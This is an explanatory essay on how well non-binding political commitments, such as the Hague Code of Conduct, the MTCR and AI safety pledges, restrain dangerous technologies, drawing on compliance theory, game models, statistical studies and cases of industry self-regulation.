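# How well non-binding political commitments restrain dangerous technologies

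## What is a non-binding political commitment, and what would count as success?

A political commitment is a public promise by a state or company about how it will behave. It creates no legal obligation, so no court can enforce it. An early and well-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states of Europe and North America agreed on principles for dealing with one another. Governments later made such promises about ballistic missiles, nuclear tests and weapons cargo. Since 2023, both governments and companies have made them about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

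Non-binding agreements have become more common while treaties have declined. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) compiles more than three thousand non-binding agreements that the United States made with foreign governments. Over roughly the same decades, the number of treaties sent to the US Senate fell from about 23 a year under President Clinton to about five a year under President Obama. Convenience explains much of this shift. The executive branch holds that it can make a non-binding agreement on almost any subject without a vote in Congress, and until recently it did not have to tell Congress. A 2022 law now requires it to report the significant ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers.

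Most of the evidence about dangerous technologies comes from a handful of instruments. The G7 states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it has had 35 members since India joined in 2016. It is an export control regime, a group of supplier states that apply common rules to sales of sensitive goods through their own national laws. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation opened in November 2002 with 93 subscribing states, which promised to show restraint in their missile programmes and to notify one another before launches. Qatar became the 145th subscriber in March 2024, according to *Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)*, a factsheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The Proliferation Security Initiative began in 2003 with 11 states that agreed to help one another stop shipments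 of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. By 2019, 107 states had endorsed its principles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* (2022). A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity that the declaring party can lift. The United States announced one on destructive anti-satellite missile tests in April 2022, and more than thirty states have since made the same pledge.

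In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI at a summit in Britain. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the time of a summit in Seoul. Some AI agreements are binding, such as the treaty the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that many of the initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

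### Legal form

Lawyers sort agreements by the law that governs them, if any does. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, drew up guidelines for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, the legal advisory body of the Organization of American States. Under these guidelines, a treaty is an agreement governed by international law, a contract is usually governed by a state's national law, and a political commitment has only political or moral force. In June 2026, the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and codifies international law, reached a similar definition. The draft, which Fife (2026) presented in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* as chair of the drafting committee, defines a non-legally binding international agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that does not, "as such", create rights or obligations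 under international law.

Both definitions leave out relevant commitments. Hollis excludes promises that one state makes on its own, such as a unilateral moratorium, and the Commission excludes those made by private entities, such as an AI company's pledge. Such moratoriums and pledges belong in any study of whether unenforceable promises restrain the parties that make them.

Whether a text is legally binding depends mainly on what its makers intended. The Institut de Droit International (1983), an association of international lawyers, looked for that intention in the wording, the circumstances of adoption and the parties' later behaviour. Hollis lists "shall" and "must" as the usual signs of a treaty, and "should" and "intend" as those of a political commitment. Titles prove little, since in 2017 the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and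 Somalia as a binding treaty. Even an express disclaimer is only "normally sufficient" evidence that a text is non-binding under the Commission's draft.

The legal form matters most after a breach. A state that breaks a treaty owes reparation, and the injured state may respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. Breaking a political commitment risks protest, embarrassment or the end of cooperation, but no legal claim. A binding UN Security Council resolution differs from both because it applies even to states that never agreed to it. North Korea has not subscribed to the Hague Code, yet its ballistic missile launches are unlawful under a series of such resolutions. Binding form does not guarantee restraint either, since the launches continue. The *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting of the Hague Code* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than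 25 missiles launched between January and late May.

National law governs people and companies inside a state, and prosecutors and courts enforce it. A company's internal policy governs only its own staff, and management can rewrite it at will. It becomes a political commitment once the company publishes it as a promise to outsiders. AI developers do this with safety frameworks, which set out the risks they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

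"Non-binding" therefore describes only a commitment's legal form, and a promise without legal force can still be exact and closely monitored. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers was a political commitment, but it capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked that Iran kept to the cap. Domestic politics in Washington strongly influenced the choice of a political commitment over a treaty. Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress, in testimony that Bradley and colleagues quote, that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, but its duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament is so loose that the parties still argue about what would breach it.

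The Hague Code combines exact promises with weak checking. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Hague Code of Conduct (HCOC)*, subscribers are to tell one another the launch window, launch area, planned direction and general class of missile before each launch. They are also to declare each year the number and class of missiles they launched. Anyone with the launch records could check these promises, but the Code has no inspectors, sanctions or compliance procedure. MTCR members, by contrast, write the shared rules into their own licensing laws, so an exporter can face prosecution for a sale that its government had only a political commitment to prevent.

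International law may still apply to a political commitment in some respects, as Forteau (2024) pointed out for the Commission in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*. A court may, for instance, draw on one to interpret a treaty. Bradley and colleagues argue that non-binding agreements often work much as binding ones do, since international law itself relies heavily on reciprocity and reputation. Bantekas (2023), in *Sketching a Theory of International Political Normativity*, goes further, arguing that states that deny any legal duty still build elaborate systems for following up their pledges, and that taking part in these systems has a normative character of its own. These arguments are reasons to take non-binding commitments seriously, but they don't show whether anyone behaved differently because of one.

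### Four steps of success

Someone who calls a political commitment a success may mean that states or companies joined it, that they complied with it, that it changed their behaviour, or that the danger fell. Each is harder to show than the one before, and people who praise such commitments often treat the first as evidence of the last.

A list of names is enough to show who has joined a commitment. Compliance means that a party's conduct matches its promise, whatever the reason. Showing compliance requires a text precise enough to test and a record of what the party did. Ideally, that record comes from verification, meaning independent checks by others, because parties can falsify their own reports. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) describes how compliance with catch quotas under the whaling treaties looked nearly perfect for decades.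 Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures.

Even honest figures would have revealed little about whether the quotas restrained whaling, because governments had set them at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Raustiala's main point is that finding a commitment's effect requires comparing what a party did with what it would have done without the commitment. Compliance records don't show this second quantity, the counterfactual. After 1991, the former Soviet states met many of their environmental obligations perfectly because their factories had stopped running. A rule can also change behavior even when most people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit on motorways, yet the limit seems to slow them down. Raustiala wrote about treaties, but the same reasoning applies to non-binding commitments.

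Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, use a school orchestra to show why high compliance can mislead. A board member who has cut rehearsals counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds as few as in a district without cuts, and decides that rehearsals were a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which promises to make, and seldom make ones they expect to break. To account for difficulty, Downs and colleagues propose measuring an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires a party to depart from what it would have done anyway.

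Suppose two states subscribe to a missile code. The first owns no missiles and plans none. It files an empty declaration on time each year and has no launches to announce, so its compliance is perfect. The second tests twenty missiles a year and had never given notice of a test. After subscribing it announces ten a year, so its compliance is 50 percent. Ranking the two by compliance would wrongly put the first ahead. Its promise had no depth, because keeping it required no change. The second state's promise meant going from no notices to twenty, and its neighbours now receive ten warnings a year that they did not have before.

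The first state's signature may still be worth something. The state gains access to other subscribers' launch notices, a benefit described to participants at a Vienna workshop in February 2026, according to the disarmament research centre VCDNP (2026). Its signature may also strengthen the expectation that states give warning of launches, and the promise might matter later if a new government wanted missiles. These claims concern other states or future years, so they need separate evidence.

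The second state's improvement does not prove that danger fell, either. Ten notices help if they cover the launches that a neighbour might mistake for an attack. They help much less if the state announces routine tests but hides trials of a new missile, and they could do harm if neighbours began to treat every unannounced launch as hostile. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never reached the radar crews, and the launch set off an alert that went up to President Yeltsin. Showing that danger fell therefore requires evidence about the danger itself, such as fewer false alarms or fewer states with long-range missiles, and some reason to credit the commitment for the change.

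### Secrecy and the missing counterfactual

Success is hard to measure from outside because governments hide their missile programmes, smugglers hide their cargo and companies guard their research. Subscribers to the Hague Code upload their notices to an online platform that Austria manages, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, so an outside researcher cannot simply count them. The Proliferation Security Initiative is even harder to judge. In 2008 the United States circulated a paper saying the initiative had played a significant part in five interdictions (stopped shipments, in one case by a refusal of overflight), but the published accounts do not name the cooperating governments. The Arms Control Association notes that such operations draw on several streams of intelligence, which makes it hard to tell how much the initiative contributed. The participants know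 most, but they have reason to report success. Much the same is true of AI companies, whose staff know which tests they ran and which releases they delayed.

Full disclosure would settle most questions about compliance, but it would not show what a party would have done without the commitment. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the party's conduct when it signed or from the trend up to then, and admit that both methods are crude. The two can also give different results. Suppose the second state had announced two tests, then four, then six in the three years before it subscribed. Ten notices would be a gain of four over the last of those years, but a gain of only two over the trend, which pointed to eight. Comparison with states that stayed out has a different weakness, the selection effect, because states that join may already have been inclined to behave well.

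A rule's effect can become visible when the rule is dropped in one place and kept elsewhere. When Montana dropped its numerical daytime speed limit in the 1990s, the share of drivers above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent within months, according to figures Raustiala cites, so the limit had been holding back a small minority. Nobody can repeal the Hague Code in one region to test its effect. Researchers can instead trace individual decisions, looking for an official who refused an export licence and cited the shared rules, or a company that held back a model because of its published threshold. Such evidence can be strong, but it is scarce and comes mostly from parties that chose to release it.

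It is even harder to judge whether a commitment has reduced danger, because so many other things affect danger. In May 2026 the Code's subscribers expressed deep concern at the continued spread of ballistic missile technology and its use in several conflicts, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Russia, a subscriber, had just attacked Kyiv and its surroundings with some 90 missiles in one night, according to the EEAS statement. The Code does not ban firing missiles in war, so the attack is poor evidence about compliance. It also cannot show whether missiles would have spread further without the Code. Raustiala faces the same difficulty in environmental law and settles for measuring changes in behaviour. Success is also harder to see than failure, because when a launch with advance notice causes no alarm, nobody can tell whether the notice prevented one.

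## Why would a state or a company keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

Governments keep political commitments mostly for the same reasons they keep treaties, since few broken treaties end in court either. Political scientists usually point to coordination, reciprocity, reputation, domestic pressure or learning. Some of these help very little when the promise is to give up something valuable.

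An unenforceable promise is easiest to keep when the parties only need to coordinate. Two aviation authorities that agree on a format for safety reports have no reason to use another one, because a report that the other side can't read is useless to both. Bradley and colleagues note that a non-binding agreement may give all the assurance the parties need when their interests converge like this. An agreed template for missile launch notices works the same way. A promise not to sell missiles is harder to keep, because the seller gives up money whatever other suppliers do.

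A party that would gain from cheating may still keep its promise for fear of retaliation. In February 2020 the United States and the Taliban made a non-binding agreement on the withdrawal of US forces from Afghanistan, with a deadline that eventually became 31 August 2021. President Biden later said that the agreement had protected Americans during the withdrawal, and that the Taliban would probably have attacked US troops if the United States had missed the deadline. Retaliation is harder to use in a large group. If one supplier sells a missile that it had promised not to sell, the others could respond by selling missiles too, but this would hurt many states that had done nothing wrong. Ronald Mitchell, whom Downs and colleagues quote, made the same point about treaties in general.

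A state may keep a promise to protect its reputation, because breaking its word to one partner may make others less willing to deal with it. But informal promises put less of that reputation at risk. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) argues that states use treaties to stake their reputation on a promise and so make it credible, while the status of informal agreements is more ambiguous. Officials act as if this difference is real. A former State Department lawyer told Bradley and colleagues that the US government preferred binding agreements when "they wanted the country to pay attention to the agreement". When George W. Bush proposed a non-binding deal on cutting nuclear weapons, Vladimir Putin insisted on a legally binding one, partly to secure the American commitment.

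Pressure can also come from inside a country. The Helsinki Final Act gave dissidents in the Soviet Union and its satellites a text they could cite against their governments, and many historians believe this helped to bring down the Soviet system. But publicity can also mobilise opponents. Duck of Minerva (2013), a political science blog, describes a model by Stephen Chaudoin in which a public finding against a government prompts those who benefit from its current policy to defend it harder. For weapons, these include arms manufacturers and military services, which are usually better organised than the citizens who want restraint.

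Governments can keep following a rule out of routine. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, observe that governments have too little time to keep reassessing whether each rule is worth following, so officials follow the existing one unless something has changed. Anyone who proposes an outright violation has to persuade the other officials. Officials who drafted a rule also have a personal stake in it. Chayes and Chayes quote Robert Hudec, a historian of the world trade system, who wrote that early meetings on the postwar trade agreement resembled a reunion of its drafters, who would have found a violation personally embarrassing.

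Finally, parties can learn from working together. The US Justice Department's antitrust division tends to sign non-binding memoranda with countries with which it has less developed relationships, such as China, India and Russia, and may later move to a binding agreement. One of its officials called the memoranda "trust-building exercises". Learning can also weaken a commitment if a party discovers that restraint is more burdensome than it expected or that its partners are cheating.

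### Why parties leave a promise informal

Governments could make many of these promises as treaties. According to Lipson, they may choose not to because they want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, escape the politics of ratification, reach agreement quickly and quietly, or keep the freedom to change or renounce the deal. Informal agreements can still be used when the stakes are high, as when the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis.

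Informality is also a matter of degree. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and implement. Parties can soften any of these features and keep the others. Softer arrangements are easier to negotiate, take away less sovereignty and leave room for adjustment when nobody knows how a rule will work in practice. But Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, argue that states unhappy with a binding rule sometimes promote a softer text elsewhere to undermine it.

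American officials gave Bradley and colleagues practical reasons for using non-binding agreements. The Environmental Protection Agency often lacks dedicated funding for its foreign projects, so it prefers agreements that do not oblige it to continue if the money runs out. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that partner agencies in Canada, Australia and India can sign only non-binding arrangements on their own authority, and that making an agreement binding can take years.

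These motives complicate any comparison between treaties and political commitments. A party has good reason to choose an informal promise if it doubts it can deliver, as the Environmental Protection Agency does, or if it never meant to deliver. If governments broke informal promises more often than treaties, the cause might be that parties less likely to deliver choose informal promises, rather than that these promises aren't legally binding.

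### How long a breach can stay hidden

A simple game shows when reciprocity can sustain a promise without a court. Suppose two states promise restraint and decide each round, say once a year, whether to keep the promise. While both keep it, each receives 3 a round. A state that cheats receives 5 a round until the other side discovers the breach. After that, restraint ends for good and each receives 1 a round.

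Each state also values a payoff next year somewhat less than the same payoff today. The discount factor, d, is the ratio of the two values, so if d = 0.9, next year's payoff is worth 90 percent as much. Permanent restraint is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which sums to 3/(1 − d). If a breach stays hidden for k rounds, the state that cheats gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d).

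Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or d^k ≥ 0.5, where d is the discount factor and k is the number of rounds a breach stays hidden. With d = 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30, while a breach is worth about 28.7 if it stays hidden for six rounds and about 30.9 if it stays hidden for seven. Restraint therefore holds if potential cheats expect to be exposed within six rounds. With d = 0.7, it holds only if they expect exposure after a single round, because 0.7² is 0.49, which is below 0.5.

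The threshold of 0.5 is the gain from cheating (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs from cheating and from collapse (5 − 1). A higher payoff from cheating raises the threshold. If cheating yielded 9 instead of 5, the threshold would be 6/8, or 0.75, and a state with d = 0.9 would keep its promise only if cheating could stay hidden for no more than two rounds.

In practice, a cheat seldom knows when it will be caught. If the other side has a constant chance, p, of discovering the breach at the end of each round, restraint holds when p is at least (1 − d)/d. The table gives both conditions for more and less patient states.

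| Discount factor | Hidden rounds tolerated, cheating pays 5 | Hidden rounds tolerated, cheating pays 9 | Chance of discovery needed per round, cheating pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 13 | 5 | 5% |

A patient state therefore needs little monitoring to keep its promises when the temptation to break them is modest. An impatient one, such as a government that expects a war or an election it may lose, needs a great deal. This is why researchers emphasize information. Dai notes that a repeated game of this kind has dominated work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. In this work, institutions supply the information about compliance that makes reciprocity and reputation possible. The methods vary widely. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, inspectors carry out both routine and special inspections.

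The formula assumes that neither side ever wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. If this mistake happens in 5 percent of rounds and causes restraint to collapse, the value of keeping the promise falls from 30 to about 24 when d = 0.9. A milder response, such as suspending cooperation for a few rounds, would limit the damage but would also do less to deter real cheating.

Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat from the start, both will cheat, however patient they are. A public promise may therefore help, even without changing the payoffs, by giving each side a reason to expect restraint from the other and defining what counts as a breach. Each state must also believe that if it cheats, the others will abandon their restraint. In a group of 35 or 145 states, the others may well keep their promises after one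 cheats, so the cheat still benefits from their restraint.

### Good compliance or easy promises?

Scholars disagree about how often the temptation to cheat is serious. Chayes and Chayes explicitly assume that states tend to comply with their international agreements. They argue that nobody could test this statistically, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They are equally sceptical of the opposite claim, that states keep their word only when it suits them.

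Chayes and Chayes give three reasons to expect states to comply with treaties. Following rules saves officials effort, long negotiations produce agreements that suit the states that sign them, and governments feel obliged to obey treaties. When states do break a rule, Chayes and Chayes think the cause is more often an ambiguous text, a lack of money or skilled staff, or a change in circumstances than a decision to cheat. If so, the remedies are clearer rules, technical help and more openness, with little need for punishment. The first two reasons also apply to political commitments, but the sense of legal obligation does not, so the case for expecting compliance is weaker without a treaty.

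Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is usually good but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. On their account, states mostly promise what they would have done anyway, so they have little to gain from cheating. They illustrate the point with a repeated tariff game in which each country would charge 100 percent without an agreement and the discount factor is 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if two periods of punishment follow a violation. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

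Arms control provides some evidence that states keep agreements mainly when they require little change. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (1972) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number, counting those the Soviet Union was already building. The second agreement (1979) cut launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. These limits were easy to obey. The naval treaty that the great powers signed in Washington in the 1920s required much more, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, which ambiguous wording can hardly explain.

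Some deep agreements did succeed without formal penalties. The treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles and cut long-range nuclear warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This is a fair caution, but it makes these cases inconclusive rather than evidence for the enforcement view.

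Oil tankers are a better test, because the rules changed while the industry stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea had little success, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks cost owners money and took up cargo space. A port inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, whereas a captain could pump oil overboard at night with little risk of being caught. In the terms of the game, a breach could now stay hidden for fewer rounds. Port authorities could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Mitchell, who documented the case, wrote that the threat of detention had changed owners' behaviour, and Downs and colleagues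 conclude that greater transparency and stronger sanctions were both critical. Because the two came together, we can't tell from this case what either would have achieved alone. *Paths to Compliance* (2003), a study of the European Union, likewise argues that monitoring and sanctions work best when combined with practical help.

The dispute matters for political commitments because they usually lack sanctions. If Downs and colleagues are right, such commitments will either require little or fail when they become burdensome to keep. They concede that their argument "fizzles" if serious temptations to cheat are rare in the areas that matter. Such temptations seem unlikely to be rare in missile sales and weapons development, where money and military advantage are at stake.

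### What the statistical tests found

The best-known attempt to separate a promise's effect from the selection effect concerns international payments. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, a member agrees not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. States could join the Fund but put off accepting this obligation for years. Because the Fund tracks restrictions, researchers can compare those of members that had accepted the obligation with those of members that had not.

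*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) used these records to study which governments accepted the obligation and which kept it. Governments tended to commit and comply when other countries in their region did so, which Simmons attributed to concern for reputation. A country that restricted payments while its neighbours did not would look like a bad place to invest. This suggests that a promise no court can enforce can still matter if markets punish a breach, though few missile programmes face that penalty.

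von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, questioned whether the promise had done the work. A government may accept Article VIII because it has already decided to open its economy, and such a decision does not show up fully in the data. Von Stein therefore modelled acceptance and later behaviour together, allowing for hidden factors that influence both. Most of the apparent effect disappeared. On this reading the treaty mainly screened states, by identifying those that were going to behave well in any case.

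Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that selection bias was a real problem, but that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A state may join because it is inclined to comply, then comply more firmly because it has joined. They also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions, and found that selection bias explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. They still found an effect of commitment when they compared signatories with similar non-signatories. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, even for a binding rule with unusually good records. Nobody has comparable data on missile restraint, so confident claims about the effect of signing a missile code deserve suspicion.

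The most favourable evidence for non-binding promises comes from environmental policy. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998) collected 14 case studies from eight areas of regulation in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*. They also found that compliance with binding agreements was often high because governments had promised only what they knew they could deliver. Non-binding declarations sometimes achieved more. Years of work under binding conventions had produced slow and vague results in the North Sea. In 1987, ministers from the surrounding countries declared that they would roughly halve the flow of nutrients and dangerous substances into vulnerable waters between 1985 and 1995. Most countries reached the target for phosphorus and missed it for nitrogen, but they did far more than before.

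The lack of a legal obligation seems to have helped here, because ministers could accept an ambitious and precise target without fearing a legal breach if they missed it. This partly answers the depth objection, because it shows that a political commitment can go deeper than a treaty, though with lower compliance. However, conditions were unusually good. The countries were rich neighbours whose voters wanted cleaner water, ministers met regularly to review progress, and binding rules followed in the 1990s. Rival military powers have few of these advantages.

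A voluntary code from the World Health Organization did less well. It asks governments to recruit doctors and nurses from abroad responsibly, so that rich countries do not leave poorer ones short of staff. Researchers interviewed informed officials and experts in four high-income countries eleven months after the code's adoption, and again after four years. Both times, most of them said the code had not directly led to any significant change in policy or regulation, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*. These are opinions rather than counts of recruited nurses, but the people interviewed had little reason to play down the code's influence.

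Disappointing results for voluntary codes would weigh more heavily against them if treaties reliably did better. A large review of the evidence suggests that they often do not. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, after searching 11 databases and sifting 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. About 82 of those gave enough detail for a combined statistical analysis, and the team ended up analysing 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

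Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable benefit on average. Some may have done harm. Studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed for diplomatic credit and faced no consequences. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

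This result is evidence against the view that publicity alone will keep states honest, but it is not decisive. The review covers only treaties that had been evaluated quantitatively, and an average over a whole field can hide successes. Weak data may also explain the lack of a measured effect, and states that accept penalties may already be more willing to comply. Studies that measured change from signature, however, found larger effects than those that started at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may shape behaviour more than the later legal steps do. If so, a political commitment could capture much of the benefit, since its makers also negotiate a text and adopt it in public. Another explanation is that governments adjust their policies before ratification, so studies that start there miss the change.

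### Companies that police themselves

Unlike a state, a company is subject to a government that can turn its promise into law. The threat of regulation is often the company's main reason to promise anything. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* models the relationship between a firm and its regulator as a repeated game. Cooperation can last if firms care enough about future dealings with the regulator to pass up a quick gain from evasion, and if the regulator has suitable sanctions and is willing to forgive. Rechtschaffen (2000) reviewed evidence from American environmental law and likewise concluded that compliance suffers when regulators lack meaningful sanctions.

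Two American industries tried to police themselves after disasters, in very different ways. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide owned the plant, and public trust in the whole chemical industry fell. In 1988 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which committed members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities. Companies had to sign up to stay in the association, but they reported on their own progress, outside audits were not compulsory, and the programme had no explicit penalties for companies that fell behind.

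King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested Responsible Care against federal records of toxic releases. The records cover individual factories, so King and Lenox could compare members of the programme with non-members in the same industry and adjust for factors such as size and type of production. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

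The usual selection effect may be reversed here. Large, well-known companies in dirtier lines of business had the most to gain from a good name, and a programme without penalties let them get one with little effort. Once some members shirk, the honest ones pay for improvements but share the credit with every member. King and Lenox could not rule out hidden differences between members and non-members, so their study does not prove that the programme slowed any company's progress. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that joining showed a commitment to faster progress.

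In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, the utilities that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant, watch operators at work and grade the plant's performance. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO revealed the grades to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face peers who knew that another accident could shut down the entire industry.

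Besides peer pressure, INPO's influence relied on the industry's insurer, which considered its grades when setting premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its managers, and top executives soon left. INPO's detailed knowledge of the plant helped bring about the change of management, but only after the regulator had acted.

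American nuclear plants became more reliable over the following two decades, with fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison, and the commission was tightening its own rules over the same period. INPO had advantages that few industries can copy. Its members were a few dozen utilities that mostly did not compete for customers, so they could share their mistakes without helping a rival. Each also stood to lose its reactors if another had an accident.

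## Do states report their missile launches as they promised?

Some of the most important subscribers to the Hague Code of Conduct (HCoC) neglected their reporting duties in the Code's early years. They now seem to mostly fulfil them, but the figures needed to check this are secret, and outsiders cannot read the launch notices. Unlike American nuclear plants, subscribers have no inspectors or regulator overseeing them.

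### What subscribers promise

The Code grew out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members could restrict their own exports but could do little about a country that built its own missiles. In 1998 North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan, and from 1999 the regime's members looked for a rule that every state might accept. *The HCoC* (Maitre and Héau, 2020) describes the result as a compromise, which left out cruise missiles. A ban on ballistic missiles was not feasible because major powers rely on them for nuclear deterrence. Most states would not accept a treaty that allowed only some countries to have missiles, and states with missiles would have opposed any legally binding text.

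The Code therefore contains a loose pledge about missiles and more exact promises about information. Subscribers pledge to show "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles, according to Brockmann and Héau in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*. The pledge sets no number or date, and subscribers may keep the missiles they have and build new ones, so a state could double its arsenal and still claim restraint. Subscribers also promise to join three UN treaties on outer space and to take care when they help another country's space programme, because a space rocket uses much of the same technology as a long-range missile.

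A subscribing state's annual declaration covers its past launches, its test sites, and its policy on missiles and space rockets. Since 2004, a state with nothing to report has been able to send a simplified "nil form". In the notice due before each launch, a state can specify whether to expect one launch or several. It gives only a broad class, such as "intercontinental ballistic missile" or "space-launch vehicle", and need not reveal the model.

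A notice posted on the Code's website reaches all subscribers at once. Subscribers can also invite one another to visit launch sites. Norway did so in 2004, Japan in 2005, and France in 2011 and 2022, but these visits were tours of space centres.

The Code also does not specify exactly which launches states should report. Maitre (2023), in *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction*, notes that some subscribers ignore missiles with a range below 500 kilometres, and that practice differs on sounding rockets, which carry research instruments up and fall back without reaching orbit. The Code sets no fixed deadline for notices either. Several states asked for clearer definitions at the 2022 annual meeting but did not get them. A government that leaves out a short-range test can therefore claim to be keeping its promise, and another subscriber would struggle to prove otherwise.

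### Who has joined, and who has anything to report

Growth in the Code's membership has slowed. Thirty-five states joined in the first seven years and 17 in the following fifteen, bringing the total to 145. Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to it, and India joined in 2016.

China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not subscribed to the Code. Participation is lowest in the Middle East, where only Iraq, Jordan, Qatar and Türkiye subscribe, according to the Ballistic Missile Non-Proliferation Youth Group's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025). Eight of the ten states in the region that own ballistic missiles are outside the Code. Their governments may fear opening their programmes to scrutiny while rivals and armed groups keep theirs hidden. The Youth Group, a programme for early-career researchers, replies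 that the Code requires so little information that a state would lose hardly anything by subscribing alone. This also suggests that its neighbours would not learn much.

Most subscribers have no missiles. According to Brockmann and Héau, at least 27 states had ballistic missiles in 2022. Eleven of them are non-subscribers (eight in the Middle East, plus China, North Korea and Pakistan), which leaves about 16 subscribers with missiles. A few others, such as Japan, launch space rockets. As a rough estimate, 20 of the 145 subscribers might have a launch to announce. Fewer will have one in any given year, because some states keep old missiles that they seldom or never test. The other 125 or so can meet their whole reporting duty by stating on an annual form that they have nothing to report.

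### The reporting record

Only about a third of subscribing states sent an annual declaration in 2005, according to Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022) in *The HCoC at Twenty*. The share rose above two thirds within a few years, which Maitre and Meyzonnade attribute to the nil form and a better website. They report that the increase came especially from states without missiles, so most of the additional declarations contained no information about missiles.

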